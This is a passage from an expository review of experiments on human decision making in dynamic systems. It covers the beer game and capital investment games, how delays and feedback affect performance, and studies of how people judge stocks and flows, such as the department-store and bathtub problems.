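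Sterman fitted much the same ordering rule to these games, with separate weights for the capital stock and the supply line. In 27 of the 49 games, the weight on the supply line was zero or indistinguishable from zero. Sterman concludes that most players ignored the supply line completely, which slightly overstates the result, since a weight estimated from only 36 decisions may be positive even if it is not distinguishable from zero. The other 22 players responded to the supply line, some of them strongly. Players who corrected shortages aggressively and gave little weight to the supply line scored clearly worse, as expected from the rule.

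The remaining explanation for these results is the difficulty of the system itself. The players had no teammates, and hidden information, bookkeeping errors and time pressure can't account for the results either. To test this explanation, Sterman had a computer play two versions of the game using the players' average weights. In the full game, the computer produced the same booms and slumps as the players. In the other version, ordering capital didn't add to the demand for capital, as would be true for a single small firm, and the industry adjusted quickly without any swings. The players' way of ordering would therefore have worked well if their orders had not affected demand.

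These results come from single games, so they don't show whether people can learn to do better. They also don't show how much of the trouble came from the surprise in the third period and uncertainty about what would happen next.

### When everyone knows the demand

If players of the beer game blame unpredictable customers, one remedy is to tell them in advance how customers behave. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, did this with 44 business students at the University of Minnesota. Weekly demand was a whole number from 0 to 8, each equally likely, and the experimenters explained this to everyone and left it written on the board throughout the game. The students played on networked computers, which did the accounting, and could earn up to $20 on top of a $5 fee if their team kept its costs down.

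When demand is stable and known, players have no reason to revise their forecasts. The best policy is to pass on each incoming order unchanged, apart from an initial adjustment of the stock. If all four players do this, the swings in orders don't grow from one firm to the next. In the experiment, however, the supplier's orders varied more than the customer's in 82 percent of the comparisons between neighboring firms. The factories' orders had 5.4 times the variance of the retailers', almost the same ratio as in Sterman's games, where the players knew nothing about demand.

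All 44 students gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. On average, one extra case in stock reduced a student's next order by 0.24 cases, and one extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. The researchers also ran an informal version with logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game. Their swings were milder, but 15 of the 16 whose data the researchers kept also gave less weight to beer on order.

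In a second experiment, 44 other students could see the current stock and backlog of all four firms on their screens. All but two still underweighted the supply line, by about as much as before, even though seeing that a supplier had run out should have helped them understand why a delivery was late and keep track of what was still on order. The variance of orders nevertheless fell by 52 percent for distributors and 37 percent for factories, but by less than 10 percent for retailers and wholesalers. Croson and Donohue suggest that distributors and factories used the display to anticipate orders.

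The benefit of sharing this information is less certain than it first appeared. Croson and Donohue reported p = 0.028 for the reduction across the whole chain, but Katok and Hyndman (2023) reported p = 0.056 for the same test in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*. Their replication was much larger than the original and was part of *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*, which repeated ten prominent experiments. Orders varied less with shared information at both participating universities. The difference was statistically significant among 224 students at Wisconsin-Madison (p = 0.048) but not among 260 at Texas at Dallas (p = 0.221).

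Croson and Donohue (2022), in *Response to Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, point out that all the Wisconsin students played together in a classroom, as in the original experiment, whereas some of the Texas students played from home. Players in the same room can see that everyone else has heard the same instructions. This is a reasonable guess at why the results differed, but the two groups differed in other ways, and nobody randomly assigned students to play in the classroom or at home.

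The replication more firmly supports the finding that swings persist when everyone knows the demand. Demand was a random whole number from 0 to 8, which has a variance of about 6.7. Without shared information, the median variance of players' orders was 20 in Texas and 31 at Wisconsin, compared with 17 in the original experiment. Some players' orders varied so much that the average variances were in the thousands. But Katok and Hyndman did not report how much weight players gave to the supply line, so their study does not confirm that part of the explanation.

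### Distrust of the other players

Knowing customer demand is of limited use to a player who doesn't trust the neighboring firms in the supply chain. A factory player who suspects that the distributor will panic may see a few extra cases of stock as sensible insurance. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) call this problem coordination risk, which arises when several people's decisions produce a joint result and nobody can be sure how the others will decide.

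To isolate it, they removed every other source of uncertainty from the beer game. Customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. All the players passed a quiz about this before the start and had it on their screens throughout. The game began in balance, with no stock, no backlog and 4 cases at each step of the pipeline. If all four players had ordered 4 cases every week, their costs would have been zero.

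None of the ten teams stayed anywhere near this. Even after the researchers excluded the two most extreme teams, factory orders averaged 19 cases a week, and the largest was 500. A wholesaler in one of the excluded teams ordered 30,000 cases in a single week. The median b was 0.08, lower than in Sterman's games.

The players set this off themselves. The researchers found that 72 percent ordered something other than 4 cases before anything unusual had happened to them. Most of these players did so in the first week, and they usually ordered more. In a questionnaire after the game, several wrote that they knew 4 was the best order but did not expect their teammates to stick to it. One retailer kept some spare stock "just in case something happened along the line". But the game starts with no spare stock, so a player can build some up only by ordering more than 4, which leaves the supplier short.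 The supplier then sees a jump in orders and concludes that teammates are indeed unreliable.

Croson and colleagues tested three changes, each in an experiment with 40 students. In the first, they publicly announced the best ordering rule, which told players to count stock and outstanding orders together. In the second, they announced the rule, replaced three of the four players with computer programs that followed it, and told the remaining player they had done this. In the third, they announced no rule but gave each firm 12 cases to start with.

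| | No change | Best rule announced | Rule announced, partners automated | 12 cases of starting stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical variation in orders (median standard deviation) | 15.7 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Median a | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Median b | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

All three changes made orders much steadier. The 1.7 for automated partners is best compared with the 3.9 for retailers in the unchanged game, since retailers also faced constant demand. By that measure the improvement is smaller but still clear. Starting stock costs money to hold, but with it the median cost of a team fell from $9,151 to $1,890.

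Distrust therefore seems to explain a good part of the swings, but it does not explain why players neglect the supply line. The differences in b between the experiments were small enough to be due to chance. Even players who had just heard the correct rule, and whose partners were programmed to follow it, typically ignored about six-sevenths of their outstanding orders. This makes it less likely that players discount the supply line because they doubt their supplier will deliver.

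The median of 0.14 makes the group look worse than it was because it leaves out the most successful players. With reliable automated partners and a clear rule, nine of the 40 students ordered the correct 4 cases every week. They never departed from the right order, so the researchers couldn't estimate b for them.

It is less clear how distrust causes harm. If players order extra because they expect trouble from others, they should stop once they have reliable partners. But 69 percent of those with automated partners still departed from 4 cases without provocation, compared with 72 percent in the unchanged game. However, a, the strength of the reaction to a shortage, did fall. Croson and colleagues compare this to driving. Someone who follows the next car closely has to brake hard whenever it slows, while someone who keeps a good distance can ease off the gas. The drop in a is large enough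 to matter, but the evidence for it is weak, with p-values between 0.067 and 0.12.

The ordering rule also doesn't capture everything the players did. When the researchers simulated a team of four players with the median settings from the unchanged game, its costs came to $1,650, far below the $9,151 of the median real team. One impulsive player can greatly raise the other three players' costs, and a simulation of four typical players leaves this out. The rule also keeps each player's target S′ fixed, but for about a fifth of the players, the researchers got a much better fit by letting it rise when large orders came in or deliveries slowed down. These players were hoarding, which can be sensible in a real shortage, when several customers compete for the same goods. In the game, though, each supplier had only one customer, and the factory could brew as much beer as anyone ordered.

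## Experiments that varied the strength of feedback

Sterman argued that feedback caused the booms and slumps in the capital investment game. Part of his evidence came from an easier version in which orders didn't add to demand, but only a computer played that version. When people do badly at one fixed task, they may have misread the screen, lost interest or struggled with the arithmetic, and it's impossible to tell which from their scores alone.

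To tell whether people do badly because the screen is confusing or because they misperceive feedback, researchers need several versions of a task that differ only in their feedback. A confusing screen should hurt performance about equally in every version, whereas misperceiving feedback should hurt it more when delays are long or when people's actions have strong side effects.

Feedback also changes the best score a player could achieve. Someone using a shower with a long pipe has to stand in cold water for longer, however skillfully they handle the tap. Researchers therefore compare each score with a benchmark for the same version of the task, and some of their disagreements come from using different benchmarks.

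### An inventory whose sales depend on production

In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) gave thirteen MIT students an inventory to manage in trials of 30 periods. They adjusted production to try to keep the inventory at its target, and incurred costs both for missing the target and for changing production. Sales drifted at random but also responded to the participant's production. Diehl varied the strength and delay of this response, and told participants before each trial which version they would play.

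At a feedback strength of +0.6, raising production by 10 units raised sales by 6, so the inventory gained only 4 units a period. At −0.6, the same increase cut sales by 6, so the inventory gained 16. When sales responded four periods late, the inventory gained 10 units a period at first, and 4 or 16 only after the delay. A participant who forgot that production affected sales would correct too little at +0.6 and too much at −0.6.

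Diehl divided the lowest possible cost by the participant's actual cost, so a perfect score is 1. These are the averages for the nine students who finished all thirteen trials:

| Delay before sales respond | −0.6 | −0.3 | No link | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2 periods | 0.45 | 0.67 | – | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 4 periods | 0.44 | 0.55 | – | 0.66 | 0.49 |

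Scores were highest when production had no effect on sales, and fell to an average of about 0.48 when the effect was most strongly negative or most strongly positive. The decline was statistically significant at the 5 percent level for negative effects but only at the 10 percent level for positive ones.

The length of the delay made no visible difference. The three rows average 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 when the version with no link is excluded. Diehl concludes in his results that delay length does not influence performance, but with nine participants he could easily have missed a moderate effect. In his abstract, he says more cautiously that he could not show an effect. The design also limited the harm delay could do, because only the side effect on sales was delayed. Changes in production affected the inventory at once, so participants could correct any drift as soon as they saw it.

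Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, combined three delays with five feedback strengths in an inventory task. Özgün and Barlas (2011), in *Analysis of the effects of different complexity factors*, cite it among experiments in which feedback strength affected performance.

### Five product launches

A new product often sells faster and faster as buyers recommend it to others. Eventually most potential buyers own one, and sales drop to replacements. A company that built factories to meet peak demand then has to pay for idle ones. Atari, the video game maker, had more than $2 billion in annual sales, then collapsed within a year.

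Paich and Sterman (1992) turned this pattern into a game in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*. Each player ran a firm for 40 quarters, setting a price and a target for production capacity every quarter. Capacity took four quarters on average to reach its target. A simulated competitor started out identical to the player's firm and followed simple rules.

The researchers varied the strength of word of mouth and the product's lifetime. Stronger word of mouth makes sales grow faster, peak higher and fall more suddenly. A longer lifetime means fewer replacement purchases, so sales fall further after the peak. Players can worsen both effects by cutting prices and expanding quickly to win market share. They gain customers sooner, those customers recruit others, and the market runs out of new buyers earlier.

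The 122 players were students at MIT's management school, most of them with several years of business experience. They played as homework over ten days, with no time limit on their decisions. Each student was assigned five trials, one in each of five markets, in one of five orders. The students kept a log, which counted toward their grade, and they earned bonus points for profit.

As a benchmark, Paich and Sterman used a rule that needs only a few numbers:

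target capacity = 0.5 × D × (1 + g)^2.88 × (B/C)^0.83

Here D is the industry's sales in the last quarter, g is their latest growth rate, B is the firm's backlog of orders and C is its current capacity. The rule targets half the market, projects the latest growth almost three quarters ahead, and adds capacity when orders pile up. It sets the price at 25 percent above unit cost. It doesn't account for the market running out of new buyers.

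Paich and Sterman expected players to do at least as well as this "naive" rule. But the rule made more money in 492 trials and the players in only 73. On average, players earned less than 24 percent of the benchmark's profit. Their results depended heavily on the market, as the researchers' statistical estimates imply:

| Player's profit as a share of the benchmark's | Short product life | Long product life |
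|---|---|---|
| Weak word of mouth | 69% | 14% |
| Strong word of mouth | 63% | −52% |

Strong word of mouth did little damage when customers soon came back for a replacement, because the extra capacity remained useful after the boom. But when word of mouth was strong and customers rarely came back, players lost an average of $121 million, while the benchmark earned $229 million.

One student's log from a first trial in the hardest market shows how this happened. The student planned to grow at the market's pace, soon guessed that the market would peak at 300,000 units, and then kept revising the figure. An entry partway through the boom reads "Build to 1,000,000 & vow never to add again." The next increases were to 1.5 million and then 5 million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million in quarter 12. The student's capacity peaked at 3.7 million in quarter 18, when orders were at their lowest,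 and by quarter 21 the firm had lost $475 million.

The rule is naive in form, but Paich and Sterman set its two exponents by searching for the values that earned the most across these same five markets. The players couldn't search the markets in advance, so part of the gap between them and the benchmark reflects that advantage. It can't easily explain the differences between markets, however, because the rule used the same exponents in all of them. Paich and Sterman also tried other benchmarks, including a rule given perfect knowledge of future demand, and still found that strong feedback hurt performance.

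### Learning the numbers without learning the market

Practice helped. Players earned 13 percent of the benchmark's profit in the first trial and 63 percent in the fifth, although their average profit did not rise between the last two. The share who beat the benchmark went from under 4 percent to 17 percent. (These percentages don't come from the same calculation as the overall average of under 24 percent. The statistical model behind that average puts the first trial at −12 percent and the fifth at 54 percent, which is an even larger improvement.)

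Paich and Sterman wanted to know what the players had learned. People can improve at a task by learning its surface features, such as the typical size of its numbers, or by learning its structure, meaning how its parts affect one another. For example, knowing which tap angle is comfortable in the shower at home doesn't help in a hotel, but understanding that the water responds late to the tap helps with any shower.

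The researchers found no sign that the gap between easy and hard markets narrowed with practice (p-values between 0.42 and 0.74). It should have narrowed if players had come to understand word of mouth and market saturation, because they would have improved most in the markets where these mattered most. Players did improve in the hard markets, but apparently by no more than in the easy ones. If practice helped equally everywhere, the average player was still losing money in the hardest market in the fifth trial, at about −21 percent of the benchmark's profit.

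This is a demanding test of learning because players met each market only once, so they could do better in the hardest one only by applying what they had learned in the others. About 23 players faced each market in each trial, and their results varied so much that a modest narrowing of the gap could have gone unnoticed.

The players' decisions provide more direct evidence. Paich and Sterman fitted a rule much like the benchmark to each trial, but allowed players to start with an expectation of how much capacity they would need and to give it more or less weight than actual sales. The estimated weights imply the following changes in target capacity, with everything else held constant:

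| | First trial | Fifth trial | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity the player expected to need (units per quarter) | 300,000 | 890,000 | – |
| Change if industry sales are twice as high | +40% | +25% | +100% |
| Change if sales are growing by 20% a quarter | −1% | +2% | +69% |
| Change if the ratio of backlog to capacity doubles | +13% | +35% | +78% |

By the fifth trial, players expected to need about three times as much capacity as they had at first, and were paying less attention to what customers were buying. Before the final trial, one student wrote that it was impossible to beat the competitor during the peak, and planned to build early for the likely level of replacement sales. The student raised capacity to about 2 million units and held it there until quarter 30, even though orders rose above 5 million.

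This worked because the researchers had kept the potential market the same size in all five scenarios, so the players were using reliable information. Outside the experiment, a manager who sized a factory for one product from the sales of the last could build far too much or too little capacity. Capacity responded slowly, but a player who knew roughly where sales would settle could build in time without forecasting the boom. Brehmer's fire chiefs did something similar when they spread their units through the forest before any fire had started.

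The players' prices are harder to defend. Raising the price when orders outran capacity would have earned more per unit and slowed the boom, and cutting it afterward would have kept the factories busier. Yet players barely adjusted their prices to the backlog in either the first trial or the fifth. They learned to expand more when orders piled up, so they understood some of the system's structure, but far from all of it.

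### When longer delays raised scores

In a 2011 experiment, Onur Özgün and Yaman Barlas, industrial engineers at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, tested delay and feedback separately, each at eight strengths. Their results seem to contradict Paich and Sterman's.

The 20 players, all engineering students, sold a skin lotion for 40 simulated weeks and chose its price and the amount of radio advertising. In the simplest version, sales responded at once, and players only had to search for the best combination. Eight players also tried versions in which sales responded two to eleven weeks late. They scored worse with a delay than in their first simple game, but among the delayed versions, they scored higher when the delay was longer. Another eight players did better as the researchers made a feedback loop stronger.

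Özgün and Barlas measured performance by how far players got from the result of doing nothing toward the result of a benchmark:

score = (player's profit − profit from doing nothing) / (benchmark profit − profit from doing nothing)

The benchmark immediately set price and advertising at the levels that would earn the most in the long run. With a delay, this reduced profit at first. Players who raised the price initially increased their profit, because they earned more on every bottle until customers reacted. Longer delays prolonged these temporary gains and postponed the benchmark's higher profits.

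Suppose doing nothing earns $40,000, the benchmark earns $110,000 and a player earns $75,000. The score is the player's gain over doing nothing divided by the benchmark's gain, which is 35/70, or 0.5. If a longer delay raises the player's profit by $5,000 and lowers the benchmark's by $10,000, the score rises to 40/60, or 0.67, even though the player's decisions are no better.

To check this explanation, Özgün and Barlas rescored the games using the profit each decision would have brought once it had taken full effect. The advantage of long delays disappeared, but longer delays did not lower the new score either. The rescoring therefore removes a contradiction but gives no evidence that the length of a delay matters.

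The choice of benchmark does not explain why stronger feedback helped. In this game, rising sales slowed deliveries, and slow deliveries discouraged new customers. This negative loop restrained growth, whereas word of mouth in Paich and Sterman's markets was a positive loop that increased it. Özgün and Barlas found that strengthening the negative loop narrowed the profit gap between good and bad combinations of price and advertising, and they believe this made the game easier to control. Players also rated the versions with stronger feedback as easier.

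### A stock with a computed optimum

A year later, the same researchers used a task with a less ambiguous measure of success. In *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity* (Özgün and Barlas, 2012), 24 engineering students managed a stock of T-shirts for 40 days. They chose how many machines to use and tried to bring the stock to 200 units and keep it there. The researchers calculated the smallest total deviation from the target that anyone could achieve in each version and subtracted it from each player's total, so that players were not penalized for deviation that a delay made unavoidable.

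Delay now clearly harmed performance. When the stock was too high, players typically cut production to the minimum, saw no change, kept production there, and ended up with far too little stock. They did much worse with delays than in the simple game at the end of the session (p < 0.001), though the difference from their first simple game was less certain (p = 0.08).

Longer delays did more harm when the effect of a decision arrived all at once than when it built up gradually from the start. This fits Brehmer's finding that people cope better with a time constant than with dead time. Players get early feedback they can use in the most gradual version, because the response begins immediately, whereas in the most abrupt one they see nothing until the whole effect arrives.

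The players knew there was a delay but not how long it was. Several afterward described sensible strategies, such as starting with an extreme setting and gradually moving toward a balance. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002) similarly found, from the reasons participants gave, that they knew what made a task complex but could not cope with it effectively.

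All groups in the T-shirt experiment improved with practice. When they returned to the simple game, players who had practiced with feedback, or with machines that responded unevenly to their settings, did better than they had at the start. Players who had practiced with delays did not, even though the simple game was easier than the ones they had been playing. They had become better at delayed games but not measurably better at managing a stock. Each group had only eight people, so the difference between groups needs confirmation.

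Feedback had no significant effect in this task, and players did slightly better with fairly weak feedback than with none. The positive loop became strong only when the stock was far from its target. Players who faced no delay reached the target quickly and stayed near it, so they rarely experienced the loop at full strength.

### How much the benchmark explains

Özgün and Barlas also returned to the lotion game in *Systemic Complexity of a Growth Management Game* (2012), comparing its players with simulated players who chose prices and advertising at random. This comparison avoids the flaw in the original scores because random players collect the same temporary gains from a delay as human players do. People easily beat the random players when sales responded at once. With delays, they did no better, and some did worse than if they had left prices and advertising unchanged for 40 weeks.

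The original score hid much of this difference. In the simple game, random players earned about $40,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $5,000. The benchmark earned nearly $114,000, which was 14.6 standard deviations above the random average. In one version with a six-week delay, it was only 5.7 standard deviations above. Scoring halfway between doing nothing and the benchmark was therefore much more unusual in the simple game than in the delayed one.

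Random play is a low standard, and a delay of several weeks leaves little time to search for two good settings in a 40-week game. The researchers wrote a program that searched systematically for higher profits, using only information available to players. It did well without a delay, but no better than doing nothing when there was one. This suggests that players did poorly with delays partly because anyone would have learned little in the time available, and not only because they misunderstood the delay.

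The choice of benchmark explains the most surprising result, that scores were higher with longer delays, but it does not explain the whole conflict. Diehl compared his participants with a true optimum and still found no effect of delay. His task delayed only a side effect of production, whereas the T-shirt task delayed production itself. Paich and Sterman kept the delay in building capacity the same in every market, so they did not test whether a longer one would have been worse. Whether "delay" or "feedback" makes a task harder may be too broad a question, since the answer depends on what is delayed and on whether the feedback loop limits errors or amplifies them.

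The effect of feedback also depends on what else is in the task. Özgün and Barlas later tested these features separately and together in *Effects of systemic complexity factors on task difficulty* (2015). Feedback alone still did not worsen performance in a stock management task, but it had a mild effect when combined with a delay. A likely reason is that players who face a delay overshoot the target, and a positive loop pushes them away harder the further they drift from it.

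## Judging what accumulates in the stock and flow experiments

The players in these inventory and market games had to control a system despite delays and side effects. In other experiments, participants control nothing. They only have to read two flows, such as the people entering and leaving a shop, and work out what happens to the total. They have all the information they need, but many still get it wrong, including graduate students who have taken calculus.

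### When is the store fullest?

In 2002, Sterman devised a problem about a department store. Participants see how many people enter and leave each minute, then say when the most people entered, when the most people left, and when the store held the most and the fewest people. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman gave some participants a 12-minute version with the entries and exits in the table below. Participants did not see the last two columns, which assume that 20 people were inside at the start.

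| Minute | Enter | Leave | Change | Inside at the end of the minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 27 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | 29 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 30 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 30 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | 21 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | 17 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 8 |

The store is fullest at the end of minutes 6 and 7, and emptiest at the end of minute 12. Finding the peak takes no addition. The total rises as long as more people enter than leave, which is the case through minute 6. In minute 7 the two flows are equal, and from minute 8 on, more people leave. On a graph of the two flows, the peak is where the lines cross.

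The total rises and then falls, so the store must be emptiest either at the start or at the end. It gains 12 people before the peak and loses 24 afterward, so it is emptiest at the end. The starting number doesn't matter for either question. If 50 people were inside at the start, every total would be 30 higher, and the store would still be fullest and emptiest at the same times.

A common mistake is to choose minute 2, when the total grows fastest. That is like assuming that a child is tallest in the year of the biggest growth spurt. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people expect a stock to have the same shape as its inflow or net flow. Few participants who answered wrongly chose the minute when the most people entered (minute 4 here). Most understood that the exits mattered too, but confused the change in the total with the total itself.

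The heuristic works in one case, when the net flow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. The US federal deficit and the national debt both rose steeply over the half-century to 2005, with a correlation of 0.80, so someone who expected them to move together would have been right most of the time. But the debt still grows when the deficit shrinks, and it falls only if the government runs a surplus.

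### Changes to the display, the setting and the incentives

In 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub. Fewer than half drew it correctly. Cronin and Gonzalez (2007) give the figure as 36 percent.

Cronin and colleagues began with 173 students in a graduate course at MIT, who saw a graph of people entering and leaving the department store over 30 minutes. All had taken calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly all could read the graph, as 96 percent knew when the most people entered and 95 percent knew when the most left. But only 44 percent knew when the store was fullest, and only 31 percent knew when it was emptiest.

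The researchers then changed the problem in several ways to find out what was causing the errors. These are the shares of correct answers to the two questions about the total:

| Participants | Version | Fullest | Emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 MIT course students | 30-minute line graph | 44% | 31% |
| 63 from a later MIT class | 12-minute line graph | 52% | 41% |
| 64 from the same class | 12-minute bar graph | 69% | 55% |
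| 78 from the same class | 12-minute table | 54% | 45% |
| 59 from the same class | The same numbers in sentences | 47% | 42% |
| 18 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates | Department store | 22% | 17% |
| 16 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates | Distance between two cars | 38% | 31% |
| 13 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates | Water in a bathtub | 23% | 31% |
| 37 George Mason undergraduates | No reward | 19% | 22% |
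| 32 George Mason undergraduates | Could leave early if correct (first attempt) | 16% | 13% |

Cronin and colleagues are right that none of these changes solved the problem, but some may have helped more than they allow. They compared the long line graph only with the short line graph and found no significant difference. But the 264 students who got any short version scored 56 and 46 percent overall, and a gap of that size over the first class would seldom arise by chance. The two classes took the course in different years, though, so they may have differed in other ways. The groups that got cars and bathtubs were so small that only a very large benefit would have been visible.

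As an incentive, the George Mason students could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, and otherwise had to stay for up to an hour. The experimenter told them which answers were wrong but not why, and they tried again. Cronin and colleagues emphasize that the students did no better on the second attempt than on the first. But of the 23 who were still wrong about the fullest minute after two attempts, nine got it right on the third. By the end of the hour, 81 percent had found the fullest minute and 84 percent the emptiest. Some may have worked out the principle, while others may have tried the conspicuous points on the graph one after another, which this kind of feedback allows.

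A warm-up exercise revealed a more basic confusion. Another 37 students were asked how many people were in a store at the end of each of the first five minutes if it started empty and ten people entered and five left every minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. The whole group then did a five-minute department store problem, and 27 and 38 percent answered correctly, somewhat better than the 8 and 16 percent among students who had no warm-up. The improvement came almost entirely from those who had done the exercise correctly. None of the others knew when the store was fullest.

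In the last experiment, 282 students from the MIT course drew the number of people in the store over 30 minutes. They only had to get the shape right, without numbers. Eighty-three percent drew it correctly when both flows were constant, but only 19 percent did when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve above a constant outflow. Of the wrong drawings, 71 percent copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Some students drew the store filling up while more people were leaving than entering.

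### How much of the error comes from the question

The psychologist Helen Fischer thinks the tests make people look worse than they are. In the thesis *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity*, Fischer (2015) argues that the usual problems present so many numbers that people start calculating, and that the graphs themselves cause errors.

In one experiment, Fischer and Christina Degen tested the effect of the starting number on 170 people. When the problem was written in sentences, 40 percent solved it without the starting number and 80 percent with it. In a version where participants drew the flows, the success rate rose from 16 percent to as much as 40 percent when they knew the starting number and saw both flows as lines rather than one as a line and one as a dot.

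The starting number doesn't affect when a store is fullest, but people who try to keep a running total have no number to start from without it. This may also explain many of the errors in the 12-minute problem. Cronin and colleagues let participants tick a box to say that the answer could not be determined, and about half or more of the wrong answers in every display were of this kind. Those participants may have wrongly believed they needed the starting number, which is a different mistake from matching the total to the flow.

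Fischer, Degen and Joachim Funke then tested understanding separately from drawing. They asked 107 people, aged 23 to 75, about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and children on a playground. When choosing a verbal answer, 89 percent knew how the inflow and outflow had to compare for the total to fall or stay level. Only 57 percent could draw the same answer on a graph. To keep the number of children constant, as many must arrive as leave, so the two lines should coincide, but 22 percent drew two separate parallel lines. From the drawings alone, a researcher would have concluded that these people had matched one pattern to another, when some of them had probably just misunderstood how to draw "equal".

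The same people also each answered one of three questions, written in plain words without a graph. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Of those asked about a bathtub, 98 percent answered correctly, compared with 90 percent for a piggy bank and 70 percent for the atmosphere. In the atmosphere question, emissions were twice as high as absorption, and participants had to choose what would happen if emissions fell by 30 percent. If absorption is 100 units a year, emissions fall from 200 to 140, so the atmosphere still gains 40 units a year.

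Fischer and Gonzalez (2013), in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, changed only the questions. They showed 148 US adults the original 30-minute graph and asked each of them the usual questions, including when the store was fullest. They also asked whether the number of people inside was increasing, decreasing or stable from minute 1 to 14, and again from minute 14 to 30. The two original questions about the total had 20 and 16 percent correct answers, compared with 57 and 77 percent for the two new ones.

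Guessing explains part of the increase. If everyone who didn't know the answer chose at random among the three options, about 36 and 66 percent knew it, still far more than before. But the new questions are also easier because they divide the graph near the point where the lines cross, so participants no longer have to discover that this point matters. Fischer and Gonzalez considered whether the new questions give away useful information, and Fischer counters in a thesis that the information did not improve answers about the flows. That is weak evidence, because about nine in ten people already got those right.

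People who answered the new questions first scored 19 percent on the original ones, compared with 18 percent for those who answered the original ones first. The order made little difference, even though answering "increasing" up to minute 14 and "decreasing" after it nearly identifies the minute when the total peaks. Many people could recognize that a total was rising or falling when asked about the right period, but did not use this to find the peak.

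Fischer and Gonzalez suggest that people fail because they look at single points instead of the whole pattern. In their experiment, people who tended to notice the overall shape of a figure rather than its small parts did somewhat better on the original questions. First looking at whole maps instead of single cities also seemed to help, but only for people who got the original questions immediately afterward. The evidence for both effects is weak, with p-values of about 0.05 in one-sided tests.

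People's errors seem to come less from the graph than from the question. Gonzalez and colleagues (2017) varied the shapes of the flows while keeping the course of the total the same, and found that the shapes were unrelated to the errors. In *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?*, participants did better with a different kind of picture, which showed each flow as an amount per unit of time. In *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, an experiment with 400 people, asking an analytical question just before the department store problem improved results only marginally.

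Courses have had mixed results too. Phuah (2010) cites a group of 163 people who did better on the two questions about the total after instruction in system dynamics. Their success rose from 38 to 60 percent on one and from 27 to 45 percent on the other. Phuah also cites another group that got worse at a manufacturing problem.

The format therefore explains much of the high error rates, and it would be wrong to conclude from them that most adults can't understand how a bathtub fills and drains. But a report on spending, emissions or staff turnover seldom comes with a question that points to the right period and offers three answers. Readers have to notice for themselves that they should compare the inflow with the outflow, which many participants failed to do.

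### Foxes, rabbits and active control

When people control a system as well as judge it, a mistaken idea about accumulation can lead to a wrong action. Jensen and Brehmer (2003), in *Understanding and control of a simple dynamic system*, examined how 15 psychology students reasoned about a simulated population of rabbits and the foxes that eat them, what strategies they used and how their understanding affected their performance. The students got a complete description of the system in four short sentences, two of which state that every rabbit has two offspring a year and every fox eats 4 percent of the rabbits.

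With R rabbits and F foxes, births add 2R rabbits a year and foxes remove 0.04 × F × R. The two flows are equal when

2R = 0.04FR, so F = 50.

The rabbit population is therefore stable with 50 foxes, whether there are a hundred rabbits or a million. Suppose there are 80 foxes and someone removes 20. The remaining 60 still eat rabbits faster than new rabbits are born, so the rabbit population keeps declining, only more slowly. A person who expects fewer foxes to mean more rabbits will think the removal has failed and may remove far too many foxes. The problem is harder still because the number of foxes depends on how much they have to eat.

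Cronin and colleagues cite this experiment among those in which people performed poorly. Fifteen students are too few to establish how closely understanding and control are linked, and later evidence is discouraging. In *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, Jensen (2005) broke the bathtub and rabbit problems into component skills and tested first-semester engineering students on them. The students' results largely matched what high school mathematics covers, but many of them misunderstood the questions about control. Strohhecker expected people who understood accumulation better to manage a stock better, but a small pilot study suggested otherwise. Misjudging accumulation can make a system harder to control, but people can also fail when they can see the totals, as most players of the capital investment game did.

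### Better every week, worse in total

The correlation heuristic does most damage when people review an activity by its weekly results while the harm depends on what has built up. Suppose a factory discharges a pollutant into a lake that can clear 30 kilograms a week. The lake already holds 100 kilograms, and fish start to die above 150. The factory reduces its discharge every week:

| Week | Discharged (kg) | Cleared by the lake (kg) | In the lake at the end of the week (kg) |
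|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 120 |
| 2 | 46 | 30 | 136 |
| 3 | 42 | 30 | 148 |
| 4 | 38 | 30 | 156 |
| 5 | 34 | 30 | 160 |

An inspector who rates each week by its discharge will see steady progress, even though the lake is at its dirtiest in week 5, when the discharge is the lowest so far. The fish begin to die in week 4. The only thing the factory did differently that week was discharge less, so the inspector might even blame the reduction. Most of the added pollution came from earlier weeks, all of which the inspector had rated as improvements. A software team could end up in the same position if every change it approved was useful but made the code slightly more complex.

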